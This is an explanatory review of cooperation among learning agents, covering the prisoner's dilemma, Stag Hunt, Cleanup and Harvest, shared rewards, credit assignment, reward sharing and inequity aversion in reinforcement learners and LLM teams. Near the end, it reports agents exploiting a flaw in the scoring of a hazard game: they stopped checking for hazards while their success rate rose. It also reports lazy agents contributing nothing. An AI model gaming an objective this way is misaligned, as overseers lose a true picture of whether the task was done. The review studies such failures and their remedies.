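# How reward design, communication and social learning foster cooperation among artificial agents

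## Why learning agents fail to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Cooperation is a long-standing problem in the field because agents that each learn to serve their own interest often settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could have been. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the agents' rewards, letting agents communicate, and letting them learn from one another's behaviour.

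A reinforcement-learning agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so an agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the agent estimates the long-run return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it explores by trying a random action. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the return suggested by its latest experience.

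An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over many steps, through text and tools. Experimenters often describe the game and the goal to it in a prompt, without training it on the game. A Q-learner may need thousands of rounds to learn that an action earns a reward, but a language model can infer this from the rules.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games with several learners by how the learners' rewards relate. In common-interest games, all agents gain or lose together, and the difficulty is coordination. In competitive games, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive games, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The hardest mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

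The simplest way to train agents in any of these settings is as independent learners, each using only its own experience and reward. Such an agent treats the others as part of its environment. But the others are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and an action that led to a high reward earlier in training may no longer do so.

### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

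| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability p. Agent 1 then earns 2p on average by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p by defecting. Defecting earns exactly 1 more for any value of p. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, which in game theory means that it earns more whatever the other agent does.

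A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If both agents defect, one that switches to cooperation lowers its own reward from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, one that switches to defection raises its own reward from 2 to 3 and lowers the other's from 2 to 0. A learner trained only on its own reward doesn't take the other's loss into account. The collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards, falls from 4 when both cooperate to 3 when one defects and 2 when both do.

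Two independent Q-learners that each start by cooperating half the time drift towards defection, because cooperation brings each of them 1 on average and defection brings 2. By the time each cooperates in only one round in ten, the averages have fallen to 0.2 and 1.2. Defection still leads by 1, so the drift continues until the pair reaches mutual defection at (1, 1).

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual defection is the only best-response equilibrium, at any rate of exploration, in a family of such games where an agent pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b. (The matrix above is the case b = 2, c = 1, with 1 added to every reward.) The paper also finds that agents can hover at a high rate of cooperation if they start with optimistic estimates and explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.29 for the matrix above.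 Defection would still earn them more reward, but their estimates are biased and they explore too little to correct them. Spontaneous cooperation between simple learners may therefore be a result of too little exploration, so it is worth checking the exploration rate before reporting it.

Language models also mostly defect in this game when simply told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 that instruction and exactly this matrix. Their average reward was 1.10, barely above the 1 that universal defection yields. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time. Defection was the correct answer to that instruction, so the result leaves open what the models would do with a different one. It does show that capable models do not cooperate by default when asked to serve one party's interest.

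Replicator dynamics model a population in which a type spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In this game a cooperator always earns 1 less than a defector facing the same population, so the share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate −x(1 − x) and falls towards zero. When Tewolde and colleagues ran such dynamics on their six models, the average reward fell from 1.10 to 1.00.

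### Greed, fear and the games that recur

If the reward for mutual cooperation in the matrix rises from 2 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Cooperation now earns 4p and defection still earns 1 + 2p, so cooperation is better whenever the other agent cooperates more than half the time. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

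Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, identify two motives for defecting: greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation, and fear, when mutual defection pays more than being the lone cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed (3 > 2) and fear (1 > 0), while Stag Hunt has only fear. Leibo and colleagues count Stag Hunt as a social dilemma because they require only one of the two motives. A stricter definition excludes it because defecting doesn't pay when the other player cooperates. Yet in Tewolde and colleagues' tests of Stag Hunt, two capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium of mutual cooperation.

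The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Each of n players holds one unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor between 1 and n, and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and a factor of 1.5, so each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributed unit returns only 0.5 to its owner, so every player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. A lone free-rider ends with 2, while the two contributors end with 1 each.

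In all these games, cooperating is a single action. Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas cooperation is a property of a whole policy, which an agent has to learn step by step, and they built small video games to study it. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Firing earns no reward in itself, but the agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful.

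Two later games of this kind have become standard, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set out their rules for five players:

- **Cleanup.** Agents earn 1 for each apple they pick in a field. A separate river fills with waste, and the more waste it holds, the more slowly apples grow. Each episode begins with just too much waste for any apple to appear, so somebody has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing.
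- **Harvest.** Agents again earn 1 per apple. Apples regrow faster where more uncollected apples stand nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Restraint costs apples now and saves the orchard for later.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which cooperators spend effort to provide something, while Harvest is a commons problem, in which they forgo something. The motives for defecting also differ. With many players, greed means that defectors get more reward than cooperators when most of the group cooperates, and fear means that they do so when few cooperate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured these motives in its own versions of the games by mixing agents trained to cooperate with agents trained selfishly. Cleanup showed greed, because once enough others clean, an agent gets more reward by staying in the field. Harvest showed fear. An agent does best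 to hold back if everyone else does, but in the open version of the map a single defector who takes the last apple from each patch badly hurts all the rest. These labels are empirical and depend on which trained agents went into the mix.

Agents in these games do much worse when each learns from its own reward than when they share one. Guo and colleagues recorded a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest with individual rewards. With one common reward for the group, the same algorithm reached 970 in Cleanup and 420 in open Harvest.

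### Playing again

Repetition alone can sustain cooperation, because agents can base their future actions on what the other has done. An agent playing the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Against it, always cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth more when γ exceeds 1/2. Here γ can also stand for the probability that another round follows, and the agents must not know which round is the last, since nothing deters defection in a final round. With γ = 0.8, two grim-trigger players earn 10 each and two unconditional defectors earn 5 each. If the types meet, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 4. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, in which agents no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator (greed) but still lose by cooperating with a defector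 (fear), so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

It is less certain that learners will find the good equilibrium and stay there. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes early work in which two learners sustained cooperation through "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action that went well and switches after one that went badly. Short-sighted learners in that work defected. Geng and colleagues found this strategy robust to exploration, whereas grim trigger lost its stability when γ was large and exploration rare. But win-stay, lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c). With the matrix above, that means γ > 1, which is impossible for an agent that discounts the future. In this dilemma, learners that remember one round are therefore left with only grim trigger, the more fragile strategy. The outlook improves with more generous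 payoffs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) let agents explore indefinitely, so they kept moving between strategies. For some payoffs and learning settings, the agents still spent most of their time in cooperative strategies.

### Incentives, information and discovery

Three obstacles hinder cooperation in these games. One is that defecting brings an agent a higher reward. This is the only obstacle in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where an agent would defect even if it knew the other's choice in advance.

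Agents also fail to cooperate because they do not know what others know or intend. In Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on p, which neither hunter can observe. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents also see only a small window of the map, so an agent picking apples in Cleanup may not know whether anyone is at the river.

The remaining obstacle is that no agent has yet discovered the cooperative behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' Cleanup, apples grow only when at least three agents clean the river, so an agent that cleans alone receives nothing and learns that cleaning is worthless. In Harvest, the penalty for overpicking arrives long after the picking, which makes the connection hard to learn. Geng and colleagues isolated the problem in Stag Hunt by starting Q-learners at mutual defection. The learners escaped only by chance, and the rate of escape fell exponentially with the number of rounds they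 averaged over before each update. Each learner also played against itself, so both sides changed strategy together. Two separate learners would presumably find it harder to escape.

Experiments rarely separate the obstacles this clearly. Agents in Cleanup may have scored zero because their incentives discouraged cleaning or because they failed to discover it. A common reward raised the score to 970, which suggests that incentives were the obstacle. But under a common reward, a cleaner is also rewarded for apples that others pick, which makes cleaning easier to discover.

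The natural conjecture is that each mechanism acts on one obstacle: changing the rewards acts on incentives, communication on information, and social learning on discovery. Social learning here means changing one's behaviour by observing other agents or using what they have found out, as when fish find food by joining others that are already eating. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) uses the term more broadly, to include agents that reshape one another's rewards, for instance by paying each other from a private budget. Such payments act on incentives, so they belong with changes to the rewards.

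The conjecture makes testable predictions. Cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on rewards, bind nobody and cannot be checked, should leave the single-round prisoner's dilemma at (1, 1), because defection still dominates after any message, but it could help agents cooperate in a Stag Hunt. A skilled cleaner should help newcomers discover the river without giving them a reason to stay there. Imitating successful agents could even do harm, because a defector in a prisoner's dilemma always looks more successful than a cooperator it plays against. One remedy may also help with more than one problem. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion, a penalty on unequal rewards, gives agents an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up much later, in which case changing the rewards would also make discovery easier.

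## One shared reward for the whole team

The bluntest way to remove a conflict of interest is to stop giving agents separate rewards. Under a shared reward, the designer computes one number from the group's result and gives that number to every agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the natural choice is the collective return:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4 | 3 |
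| **Agent 1 defects** | 3 | 2 |

If agent 2 cooperates with probability p, agent 1 now earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p by cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p by defecting. Cooperation earns 1 more than defection for any p, the same margin by which defection led before. Two independent learners should therefore move towards mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2 under the original payoffs.

With a common reward, what is best for the group is also best for each agent, though Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, add the condition that the agents coordinate. To see why this condition matters, consider a game in which three agents each choose to work or idle. The team earns 10 if at least two work, and loses 1 for every worker. Each agent receives the team's total, G.

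| Number working | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward G** | 0 | −1 | 8 | 7 |

The highest shared reward is 8, when two agents work. But if all three are idle, an agent that starts working alone lowers everyone's reward from 0 to −1. All three staying idle is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the agents' interests don't conflict.

### Credit and noise

A shared reward also doesn't show which agents earned it. When agents 1 and 2 work and agent 3 idles, all three receive 8, and agent 3's learning rule counts those 8 points in favour of idling. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to a result. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the field's four main challenges.

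The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose the shared reward G is the sum of n independent contributions, each with variance σ². To tell which of two actions is better, an agent has to detect a difference δ in the average reward, while its teammates add noise with variance (n − 1)σ². The number of trials it needs is roughly proportional to (n − 1)σ²/δ². Going from two agents to ten therefore multiplies both the variance of this noise and the number of trials by about nine. Dividing the reward by n doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise's standard deviation by the same factor.

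A shared reward can lead to the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent learns to contribute little while its teammates do most of the work. This can happen when one agent learns something useful before the others do. The team's reward is then already fairly high, and a second agent that explores is likely to get in the way and lower it, so the second agent learns to stay inactive. This differs from free-riding in a public goods game, where an agent with its own reward gains by holding back. A lazy agent loses as much as its teammates do, because it has failed to learn behaviour that would have raised the reward they all share.

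### Difference rewards and COMA

One remedy is to ask what the team would have earned without a given agent's contribution. The difference reward is

D_i = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default).

Wolpert and Tumer described rewards of this kind in 2001. In the three-agent game, the default action here is idling. When two agents work, switching either one to idling drops G from 8 to −1, so each worker's difference reward is 8 − (−1) = 9. A third agent would get 7 − 8 = −1 for joining them and 0 for idling. Under the plain shared reward, it would get 8 for idling.

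The difference reward D_i stays aligned with G because the subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change in that action changes D_i and G by the same amount. For example, if the other two agents each work half the time, the team earns 5.5 on average when agent i works and 1.5 when it idles. Agent i's difference reward averages 4 and 0 in the same two cases, so the gap is 4 under both rewards. The two rewards differ in noise. When G is a sum of independent contributions, the subtraction exactly cancels the other agents' contributions and the noise they add.

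Because the difference reward is aligned with G, it also has G's bad equilibria. An agent that works alone gets −1 − 0 = −1, so all agents staying idle is still an equilibrium.

Computing a difference reward requires knowing what G would have been after an action that nobody took. A simulator can rerun the episode, but that is expensive with many agents. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a learned estimate instead. During training, a central network called a critic sees the state s and all the agents' actions, and estimates the team's return Q. Each agent's learning signal, its advantage, is

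A_i = Q(s, all actions) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, the same actions, with agent i's replaced by b),

where π_i(b) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to action b. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the return to expect if the others acted as they did and agent i drew its action afresh. Suppose agent 2 is working, agent 3 is idle and agent 1 works half the time. The baseline is then (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5, so agent 1's advantage is +4.5 if it works and −4.5 if it idles. The agents need the critic only during training and afterwards act on their own observations.

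### Value decomposition: VDN and QMIX

Two other methods from 2018 split the team's value into parts that each agent can maximise alone. In VDN (value-decomposition networks), by Sunehag and colleagues, every agent i has its own value function Q_i, and the team's value is their sum:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n.

Training fits only Q_tot, the sum of the agents' Q_i values, to the shared reward, and adjusts each Q_i to improve that fit. Each agent then picks the action that maximises its own Q_i. Because the sum is largest when every Q_i is, these separate choices also maximise Q_tot.

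QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the parts in more complicated ways. Its one constraint is that the mix be monotonic:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so separate choices still maximise the total.

How well this works depends on the game. The shared reward in the prisoner's dilemma is 2 plus 1 per cooperator, which a sum captures exactly. A sum can't capture the three-agent game exactly, because working raises the shared reward only when exactly one other agent works. A sum fitted to random play would credit each agent with 4 for working, so all three would work and the team would get 7 instead of 8. QMIX can't represent the game exactly either, because its constraint requires each agent's better action to be the same whatever the others do.

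Later studies made it less clear that such methods were necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the team reward alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These agents matched those trained with credit-assignment methods on the same benchmarks, which are built on the video game StarCraft. Noise from teammates averages out over enough experience, so a simpler method can sometimes do as well.

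### Teams of language models

Training language models in teams raises the question again, since one episode may contain thousands of words from each agent. Most of this work builds on group-relative training, which samples several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the model's output in those that score above the group's average. In a team, the agents make each attempt together, and in the simplest version every agent's output gets the same signal.

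Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model this way, with no leader and no assigned roles. The team's reward was

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × the fraction of the team's token allowance spent),

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model generates.) A team that succeeds after spending half its allowance therefore earns 0.875. Jha and colleagues avoided averaging the agents' individual results because that would have rewarded each agent for being right itself.

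In one task, each agent held a private number and an agent had to submit the complete sorted list. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own correct list, although both could send the same messages. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so under individual rewards more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many never sent their own. A third set of teams, which learned by imitating successful attempts, succeeded 35% of the time.

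In the other task, the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit, which any of them could find alone. Success rates there did not differ significantly between shared and individual rewards. The shared reward helped only where individual rewards had set the agents against one another, as the argument from incentives predicts. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact figures may differ in a repeat.

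The trained teams also coped with some increase in team size. With eight agents, they assembled the list more than twenty times as often as the imitation-trained teams, but with sixteen, every method struggled. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded with probability q, an agent in a team of n collects everything with probability q^(n−1). At q = 0.95, this probability is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen.

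Zarov and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with one copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acting as a chief executive that hires up to eight other copies as specialists. All the copies train on one collective reward, with no estimate of what each contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, the full organisation beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Coding scores mostly did not improve, and on one benchmark the organisation's score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

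Much of this gain came from extra computation. A single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. Zarov and colleagues also needed very large batches to get a usable signal, starting with 200 groups of sixteen attempts per update and rising to as many as 900 groups. They are unsure whether the approach alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

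Lazy agents appear among language models too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an existing method that trains a planner and a reasoner to solve mathematics problems in alternating turns. To measure how much a message mattered, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how far the predicted next message changed. During training, the reasoner's influence fell towards zero, and the reasoner often left its turn blank or copied the planner. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 52.0%, below the 55.1% of a single trained agent.

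Part of the cause was an unintended effect of the training rule, which divided each attempt's signal by its number of turns. When two attempts had the same good result, the shorter one usually counted for more, and short attempts tended to have blank turns. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, added credit for each message's measured influence and rewarded the reasoner for starting over when its earlier work was misleading it. The average rose to 58.4%. Without the influence credit, the score on one olympiad benchmark dropped from 52.3% to 45.3%, so finer credit did matter in this case.

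Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, returned to the difference reward. They trained one model alongside three larger models that did not learn, and at first rewarded it with the team's score minus the team's average score without it. But group-relative training already subtracts the average over attempts at the same question. The team's score without the model is the same for all those attempts, so it cancels, and rewarding the model with the team's score alone gives the identical signal. The team therefore never has to be run without the model. A counterfactual baseline recomputed from what the partners did in each attempt would not cancel, because it varies between attempts, and it could still remove noise.

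Feng and colleagues' method improved team performance by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on how the models collaborated, and produced the best collaborator in 21 of 24 settings. Training the model on its own correctness sometimes improved its performance alone but made the team perform worse.

Several other results favour finer credit assignment on harder tasks. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method that scales each agent's signal by its own reward statistics. The method gained 5.6% on mathematics tasks where standard group-relative training of the team broke down. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026) found that a central critic like COMA's made little difference on short tasks with frequent rewards but did better on tasks that were long or had rare rewards. Zhao (2026) reports the largest gain in *Stronger-MAS*,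 where jointly trained teams whose signals were grouped by agent and by turn solved 96.0–99.5% of long planning tasks, against 14.0–47.0% for a single trained agent. That comparison changes both the number of agents and the way they learn, so it does not isolate the value of credit assignment.

Training a model on a shared team reward does not necessarily make it more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested their model at several points in training on an eight-player Stag Hunt in which the players had separate payoffs. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents cited the risk of relying on others, but they did not appeal to self-interest more often.

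### Where a shared reward is unavailable

A shared reward requires someone with the authority to set every agent's reward. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that joint training presumes a fixed team, whereas agents on a network often belong to different parties. If only one owner adopts the collective return, that owner ends up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one owner trains agent 1 on the collective return and the other trains agent 2 on its own reward, agent 1 learns to cooperate and agent 2 learns to defect. The first owner then gets 0 and the second gets 3, whereas the first would have got 1 with a selfish agent.

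Dividing real earnings among the agents creates a problem that giving each a copy of the total does not. Economists call it moral hazard in teams: an agent bears the full cost of effort that others cannot observe, but receives only a share α of what the effort produces. If effort costs c and adds ΔY to the team's output, it is worthwhile for the group when ΔY > c but for the agent only when αΔY > c. With ten agents and equal shares, effort that costs 1 must add more than 10 to be worthwhile for the agent. Difference rewards do not solve this if the owners want actual payments, because the rewards can total more than the team earns, as in the three-agent game, where the two workers would be owed 18 from a result worth 8.

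*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how language models respond to such shares. In the game, an agent could answer an easy question for its own benefit or pay to discover a hidden hazard in another agent's task and warn it. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when its share was just large enough to make paying worthwhile, and never when it was just too small. Claude Opus 4.8, however, paid in 46.3% of the cases where doing so was a private loss, and Fable 5 in 97.9%.

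People who don't control agents' training can still tell them to pursue a common goal, but this is a weak substitute for a shared reward. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed eight models to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where helping cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Small incentives to share improved the results of models that could cooperate but didn't.

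A shared reward works even less well in large populations that agents can join and leave, including those with a single owner. Each added agent makes the reward signal noisier, and as membership changes, the team that earns a reward may have different members from the team that trained for it.

The group's result must also be measurable and hard for the agents to game. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the agents' average score in the hazard game. The whole team then chose correctly 100% of the time, up from 22.2%, while the share of agents that paid to check for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The hazard had always been the option with the highest visible value, and the new instructions exploited that pattern. When Malenfant broke the link between value and hazard, the team's success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued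 option became the hazard, it fell to zero.

Better credit assignment alone would not have prevented this, because a difference reward is aligned with G even where G is flawed. Malenfant's remedy also changed the training episodes, pairing ones that looked identical but had different hidden hazards, so the agents could no longer guess the hazard from what they saw. Trained on these pairs and given credit for what each check contributed, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 learned to check, warn and act on the warnings almost every time, and they kept doing so when the hazard moved.

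## Rewards that make each agent care about the others

A shared reward gives every agent's result equal weight, which is more than many dilemmas require. A social preference is a term in an agent's reward that depends on what other agents receive, and a designer can make it weaker than that. With two agents, the simplest version mixes their rewards:

u_i = (1 − w)r_i + w·r_j

Here r_i is agent i's own reward, r_j is the other agent's, and w is the weight on the other. An agent with w = 0 is selfish. One with w = 1/2 maximises half the collective return, so it makes the same choices as it would under a shared reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1's mixed reward is:

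| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2 | 3w |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3 − 3w | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperation is better when 2 > 3 − 3w. Against a defector, it is better when 3w > 1. Both conditions reduce to w > 1/3, so cooperation strictly dominates above that weight. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it is worthwhile when the agent values the other's reward more than half as much as its own, which is the case when w > 1/3. At w = 0.4, cooperation leads by 0.2 in both columns.

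### The smallest share that works

Agents' rewards can also become mixed when the agents actually give each other part of what they earn. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) considered agents that commit in advance to giving away a fixed proportion of their reward, and asked what largest share, s, each could keep while cooperation remained dominant. For two agents, s = 1 − w, so each can keep up to two thirds in this prisoner's dilemma.

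Larger groups have to share more. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent d and gives the others c in total, and that every agent keeps s and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1. Cooperating then costs the agent s·d and brings back (1 − s)c/(n − 1), so it pays when

s < c/(c + d(n − 1)).

With c = 2 and d = 1, each agent can keep up to 67% of its reward in a pair, 33% in a group of five and 18% in a group of ten. Under a full team reward, each agent keeps s = 1/n, or 10% in a group of ten, so the extra share it can keep without a full team reward shrinks as the group grows. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one other agent, and that agent knows who helped it and sends its transfers to that helper, every agent can keep two thirds of its reward in a group of any size.

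Equal sharing also fails to solve some coordination problems. If a group does best when only two of three identical agents cooperate, equal sharing treats all three alike and doesn't determine which should hold back. Willis and colleagues show that an unequal scheme can solve this problem, provided the agents choose beforehand which one will hold back.

Nobody can derive the threshold by hand in games such as Cleanup and Harvest, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained seven agents selfishly, then made them share more and more of their rewards until the group's return stopped improving. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. In Harvest, the average collective return rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, it rose from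 3,646 at 33% to a peak of 4,613 at 25%. An agent therefore had to value another's apple about two fifths as much as its own in Harvest and half as much in Cleanup, close to the ratio in the matrix. One agent in Cleanup only cleaned, and its entire reward came from its share of the apples the others picked.

When Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had never met others, the best results in both games came from sharing rewards only up to the threshold, rather than from a full team reward. They suggest that an agent learns the effects of its actions more easily when it has a larger stake in its own apples. Each setting had five training runs, so the advantage over the team reward is less certain than the jump at the threshold. The Harvest agents remained inefficient even with sharing, since all seven together collected fewer apples than one agent did alone.

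A third game, in which agents eat different kinds of mushroom, clearly shows the difference between having an incentive to cooperate and discovering it. Sharing rewards did not help in this game. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everybody. Selfish agents trained from scratch did not discover this because the benefit came much later. They learned it when the experimenters added players one at a time.

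### Envy and guilt

An agent can also care about how its reward compares with the others'. Hughes and colleagues took a model of human fairness from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which an agent among N receives

u_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0).

The α term penalises the agent for being behind, which is a crude model of envy. The β term penalises it for being ahead, a crude model of guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 now receives:

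| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2 | −3α |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

If β exceeds 1/3, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. Defection remains the best reply to defection whatever the parameters, because −3α is never above 1, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because guilt removes only greed, whereas reward mixing above its threshold also removes fear. Envy makes mutual defection harder to escape. With β = 1/2 and no envy, an agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 2/3. With α = 1/2, that threshold rises to 5/6.

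In a game that lasts many steps, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so comparing them step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running total that fades over time,

e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where λ is a constant that helps to set the speed of fading, and put these totals into the envy and guilt terms in place of the raw rewards. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β looks far too small beside the threshold of 1/3, but an agent that stays ahead pays for the same apple again at every step until the total fades. If γλ were 0.9, the charges for one apple would add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

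Groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest, and could fine each other. A fine subtracted 1 from the reward of the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target's. In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents took to cleaning large amounts of waste, and the collective return rose far above that of selfish agents. Cleaning makes apples grow for others, so an agent that is ahead quickly learns that cleaning reduces its guilt penalty. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning the river more rewarding.

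In Harvest the pattern reversed, and envy helped much more than guilt. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, because holding back affects the others' rewards only through the changing arrangement of apples, which makes the signal noisy. One envious agent in five was enough. That agent fell behind whenever others overharvested, and it could narrow the gap by fining them, which penalised overharvesting just as it happened. But the fines also destroyed a lot of reward, so the group's return improved much less than the number of apples it ate. The matrix has no fines, which is why envy looks purely harmful there.

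Hughes and colleagues argued that these penalties act as an early warning, and they tested this by delaying them. When delayed, the guilt penalty no longer helped in Cleanup, and the envy penalty no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by making defection less profitable overall, the delay should have mattered much less. So changing the rewards can also solve part of the discovery problem.

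The benefit does not appear in every version of these games. Kim and Sycara (2025) found in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent version of Cleanup where two agents always started near the waste and two near the apples.

### Target distributions and mixed populations

A penalty on inequality is zero when everyone is equally badly off, as under mutual defection. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a version of this problem with social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person would like to divide rewards with others. They described any division by an angle,

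θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and gave each agent a target angle, with a penalty proportional to its distance from the target. At 0° the agent wants everything for itself, at 45° it wants an equal split, and at 90° it wants the others to have everything. The angle is 45° whether everyone collects one apple or a hundred.

Each population had 30 agents, and five of them played in each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The Harvest map divided its apples into separate patches. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same.

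| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Agents that all aimed for an equal split in Harvest got one, but they collected less than half as much as the pure altruists. No altruist had an incentive to eat the apples itself, so most worked for the others while a few specialised in receiving. The altruists' high total therefore went to a small minority.

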